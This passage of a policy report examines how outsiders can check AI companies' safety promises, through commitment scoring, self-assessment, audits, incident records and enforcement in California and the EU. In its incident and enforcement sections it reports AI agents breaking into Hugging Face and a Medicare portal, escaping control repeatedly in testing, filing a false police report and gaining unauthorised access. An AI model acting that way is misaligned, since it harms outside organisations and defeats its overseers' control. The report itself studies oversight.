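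The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the original wording. The commitment to protect model weights, for example, became three indicators: storing the weights securely, running a programme to detect insider threats, and limiting access to staff who need it. A company earned a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, contained enough evidence that it had met the indicator. They did not use leaks or press reports. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest.

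The table shows the average for all sixteen companies and the scores of six of them, in per cent.

| Commitment | Average | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Microsoft | Meta | Apple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack their own models to find flaws | 35 | 100 | 100 | 67 | 33 | 67 | 0 |
| Share information on risks | 53 | 100 | 100 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 25 |
| Protect model weights | 17 or 23 | 67 | 67 | 33 | 67 | 0 | 0 |
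| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | 92 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Report publicly on models | 64 | 71 | 100 | 86 | 71 | 71 | 14 |
| Research risks to society | 55 | 75 | 50 | 100 | 75 | 75 | 50 |
| Address society's greatest challenges | 35 | 67 | 0 | 67 | 67 | 67 | 0 |
| **All 30 indicators** | **53** | **83** | **80** | **77** | **73** | **67** | **13** |

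The 92 per cent average for marking AI-generated content is inflated because companies that make no audio or image models received full marks. The eight companies that do make them averaged 84 per cent. The average for protecting model weights is 17 per cent in the study's summary but 23 per cent in its results, because Palantir counts as 0 in one calculation and 100 in the other.

A low score does not prove that a company broke its promise. Only the commitment on public reporting obliged companies to publish anything. A company may have an excellent programme for detecting insider threats and not disclose it, to avoid helping thieves. The researchers may also have missed published evidence, since companies often remove old documents or make them hard to find. A promise to protect model weights also has little relevance to a company that develops hardly any models.

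For each of the three indicators on protecting model weights, at least one company had published enough to earn the point. Wang and colleagues conclude that other companies could probably disclose more without weakening their security.

A high score does not prove that a company kept its promise, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct conflicted with them. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers were stricter with Salesforce, which cited its rewards for people who report security flaws but received no point because it had not specified that the rewards covered its AI systems.

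The study is therefore best read as a measure of how much evidence companies offered for their promises. To make the next set of commitments easier to check, Wang and colleagues recommend that governments specify in advance what evidence would be enough. Companies could then report on each one after, for example, six months.

### Breaches that companies find themselves

A company's own staff can see records that outside researchers cannot, and the regular self-assessment under the EU Code uses this access. The company must list and explain its breaches, set out what it has to do to comply in future and, if further breaches are a risk, prepare a plan to prevent them.

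The invented company could record its late test like this:

> We changed the biology filter on 3 November and should have tested it by 10 November. We tested it on 20 November because the outside firm had no testers free. The filter's score had not changed. We will have a contract with a second firm by 15 January.

Few readers would think worse of the company for this entry, and it gives them a date for checking the remedy. But the Code doesn't require companies to publish their assessments, so the public may never see one.

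Anthropic published the results of a similar review in October 2024, when it announced version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It had completed one set of tests three days late and had been unclear about where to record changes to its tests. It had also run some tests without standard techniques that might have slightly improved the model's performance. Anthropic judged that these shortfalls posed minimal risk.

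The weaker tests matter more than the late ones, because a test that underestimates a model can lead a company to skip safeguards the model needs. Anthropic deserves credit for mentioning them, but it decided for itself how serious they were. Self-assessment works best for breaches the company is looking for. OpenAI's failure to monitor the models that broke into Hugging Face was much more serious, and the company admitted it only after the break-in.

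### Outside reviewers and auditors

An outside reviewer can examine a company's judgement of its own risk. Anthropic's policy provides for external reviews of its Risk Reports, but requires one only in narrow circumstances or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks. METR reviewed the unredacted text of a forerunner to these reports, Anthropic's 2025 report on sabotage. It agreed that the risk was very low but disagreed with parts of the argument, which readers would not have learned from Anthropic's report alone.

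A reviewer who reads a company's report but not the underlying test records can check the company's reasoning better than its facts, because the reviewer has to trust that the company described its tests correctly. An auditor with access to the records, staff and computer systems can check whether the company followed its policy, so Illinois's annual audits could add a great deal when they begin in 2028.

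Audits may come sooner under a voluntary federal arrangement. On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump ("Super Intelligence" is his administration's name for AI in general, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?*). According to Reuters (December 2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the White House announced on 3 December that six companies had agreed to the following dates:

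- by 31 December 2026, each company forms an internal safety team and hires an outside auditor
- by 31 January 2027, minimum standards for internal controls are due

The six are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. These dates make the accord easier to check than the promises of 2023, if the companies announce whom they hire. However, the companies must choose their auditors a month before the standards are due, so an auditor could start work without knowing what to measure the company against, and a company could choose a firm that turns out to lack the necessary skills. The public will learn little from an audit unless the auditor can see internal records and publish its main findings.

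### What incidents reveal

Incidents give outsiders some of their best evidence, because they show how safeguards worked under conditions the company did not choose. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the most important example so far. California sued OpenAI that November, and the Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes an attack that lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves). OpenAI learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

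Readers could not have learned this from OpenAI's policies. A framework can require monitoring, but it does not show whether the monitors cover experimental models, how quickly they raise an alarm or whether staff act on it. The incident answered each of these questions for at least one case. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it tested such models under strict control and constant oversight. If it did, the incident is evidence about whether that assurance was true as well as about how well the safeguard worked.

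According to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026), an OpenAI agent breached a government portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, in June, but the government did not hear of it until September. The prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

The delay could mean that OpenAI discovered the breach late, which poor monitoring would explain, or that it knew and waited, which would be a failure of governance. An incident report should therefore give the dates when the incident happened, when the company discovered it and when it told the people affected. The last date is easy to overlook because the American and European rules on incidents require companies to report to American and European officials, but do not ensure that an affected organisation in Australia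 hears about the incident.

Published incidents are also an incomplete record. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Fortune, October 2026) counted 19 cases that OpenAI had published by 16 October, most of them from May or June. A month later, the California Attorney General's Office stated that OpenAI had admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents, according to *California sues OpenAI over safety failures in AI agent tests* (Radar Digital, 2026). If the testing and disclosure figures count the same kind of event, OpenAI had disclosed about a third of them. They may not, since a brief, harmless escape could count as a loss of control but not as an incident OpenAI thought worth publishing.

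Ranking companies by the number of incidents they disclose would be a mistake, because a company that monitors its agents closely and publishes every problem will look worse than one that notices nothing. Other developers have had incidents too. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a lawsuit by four nonprofits against five AI companies, cites a false report that an Anthropic model submitted to the Philadelphia police. It would be fairer to compare how long each company took to notice similar incidents and who noticed them first.

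### Enforcement in California

Only California's Attorney General can sue for fines under SB 53, whether for misleading statements or for breaches of a company's own framework. A customer or campaign group that finds a violation therefore has to persuade the Attorney General to sue.

In September 2026, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken California's AI safety law at least three times that year, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). In its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, OpenAI promised to assess each new model for the risks of cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and to assign it a tier from one to three for each risk. But its system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September contained no tiers.

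OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. It had tested the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it described as the foundation of its approach, and had rated Astra "critical" for cyberattacks. It said the newer framework explained how its practices fitted particular legal requirements. This defence is plausible for cyberattacks, where a reader could perhaps translate a rating under one framework into a rating under the other. It is much weaker for loss of control because, according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework has no assessment of that risk.

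If OpenAI never assigned the missing tiers, it probably broke its framework. If it assigned them but kept them private, it may have followed the framework but failed to publish the summary of its risk assessments that SB 53 requires. The state could find out which happened by asking for the internal assessments. Either way, the complaint concerns OpenAI's compliance and does not establish that Astra was more dangerous than the company had said.

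California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, was already investigating OpenAI for a different reason. In August he announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and at the end of September he served the company with a subpoena, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on 16 November.

The suit alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and did not comply with its own internal policies, accusations that closely resemble the two offences in SB 53. But the legal grounds on the complaint's title page are California's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which let Bonta ask for more than a fine. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes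 after the Hugging Face hack*).

OpenAI responded that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI company had identified. It said that since the incident it had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone). The California Attorney General's Office complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages, while OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. No court has yet ruled on these allegations. Still, the dispute shows how hard it is to check a company's conduct, since even a state with subpoena powers says it cannot get a full list of incidents.

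The four nonprofits also rely on the unfair competition law in their suit, filed on 12 November against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. If the suit succeeds, private groups will have a way to challenge AI companies in court that SB 53 does not provide.

### Enforcement in the European Union

The AI Office can see internal documents without a lawsuit. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand information from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate their models and request access to them. It can also restrict a model's availability and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models*.

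Documents can show whether a company followed its framework, while an independent evaluation can show whether the company's published test results are accurate. But evaluations take skilled people. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit responsible for them had only 36 staff when the powers took effect.

The office began with documents. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, and providers of the models with the greatest risks received additional questions about their safety duties (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, described the subjects in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission wanted to know:

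- how companies protect their models from theft, whether by people or by AI
- how much access they give to outside evaluators
- what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders
- how they monitor the use of their models after release

These are sensible choices, because a company can describe each of them reassuringly in a framework without revealing much about what it does. The request about outside recommendations is particularly useful, because a company may truthfully report that experts tested its model but leave out that it ignored their advice.

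Virkkunen did not name the companies in August. She said the Commission had not written to every provider because it had already been in close contact with some. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request and then impose a fine.

In October Virkkunen disclosed that the EU AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a report by Euronews, links the requests to the Hugging Face attack and to an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The companies had volunteered documents, but the office found them insufficient. It is unclear whether these requests were new, since the subjects Virkkunen mentioned largely match those of the August requests.

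According to the same account, lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers the incidents. One likely difficulty is that the Act regulates models that companies offer in the EU, while OpenAI's agents were running on experimental versions inside the company. If the Act does not apply, the EU will have little power over the stage of development where the most serious known failure occurred.

The answers to the AI Office's requests may remain confidential, so the public may learn only the outcome. But outsiders can contribute evidence through the office's complaint tool, its channel for businesses that build on other companies' models, and its whistleblower channel (Mätzler). The whistleblower channel is probably the most valuable for finding out whether a company follows its own policy, because employees are often the only people who know.

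### Do penalties encourage vague policies?

The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI only because OpenAI had promised something specific, which supports the objection that SB 53's fines reward vague frameworks. If OpenAI had written that it would "assess relevant risks as appropriate", The Midas Project would have had no missing tiers to find. One of the four tiers concerned harmful manipulation, which is not on California's list of catastrophic risks. Other companies' lawyers will have noticed that OpenAI may have exposed itself to a penalty by promising more than California required.

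The fine is probably too small to explain much of the vagueness. Large developers under SB 53 have annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum fine for one violation is less than 0.2 per cent of that revenue. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, it is 0.005 per cent, while the EU's ceiling of 3 per cent would be $600 million. Bad publicity and lawsuits like Bonta's are greater threats to a company, but they can also follow a broken voluntary promise, so removing the fine would not make companies much more precise.

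Vague promises also carry legal risk. The suit against OpenAI challenges broad reassurances about control and oversight as well as precise rules. If the court agrees that the reassurances were misleading, companies will have a reason to describe their practices exactly. A statement such as "we monitor the models that our customers use, but not those in early testing" would be uncomfortable to publish but hard to call deceptive.

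Singer and colleagues' Carnegie Endowment report describes SB 53 as a way to "trust but verify." Companies design their own safety practices because they have most of the expertise, and government bodies check their claims. On this view, it is acceptable for companies to write their own policies as long as somebody checks them. The law is meant to produce evidence for later legislation, since acting too early may lock in rules that do not work and waiting may leave the public exposed.

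This only partly answers the objection, because a government cannot verify a claim that is too vague to be wrong. It works if California requires a minimum level of detail or can examine companies' practices directly. Singer and colleagues themselves conclude that the state needs a stronger system for evaluating models.

In August 2026, a month after it disclosed the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). A company that expects stricter rules anyway may prefer to help shape them, but its support still makes it harder for others to argue that such rules are unworkable.

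The most developed proposal is AB 1, a bill that Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced on 7 December 2026 with the formal support of Bonta's department. It would place evaluators inside AI companies, strengthen enforcement and lower the law's threshold to 10²⁵ calculations, the same as the EU's, according to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz strongly supports the bill but expects its sponsors to fix some technical problems.

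Companies would gain less from vague writing if evaluators worked inside them. Suppose the invented company promises only "appropriate monitoring" of its agents. A reader of the framework can't tell whether that is enough, but an evaluator inside the company could report that it monitors 60 per cent of its agents and checks alarms only on weekdays. Much would depend on who pays the evaluators, what they may see and whether they can publish their findings.

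California could also charge a much lower fine for a breach that a company finds, publishes and corrects on its own. The invented company could then admit its late filter test without much legal risk, but would face the full penalty if it hid the delay and a regulator found out. Companies would have less reason to avoid precise promises, and the public would see more of the breaches that now stay in internal records. The lower fine should not apply to a company that reports the same breach year after year, because the company could otherwise keep ignoring its policy and pay only the lower fine.
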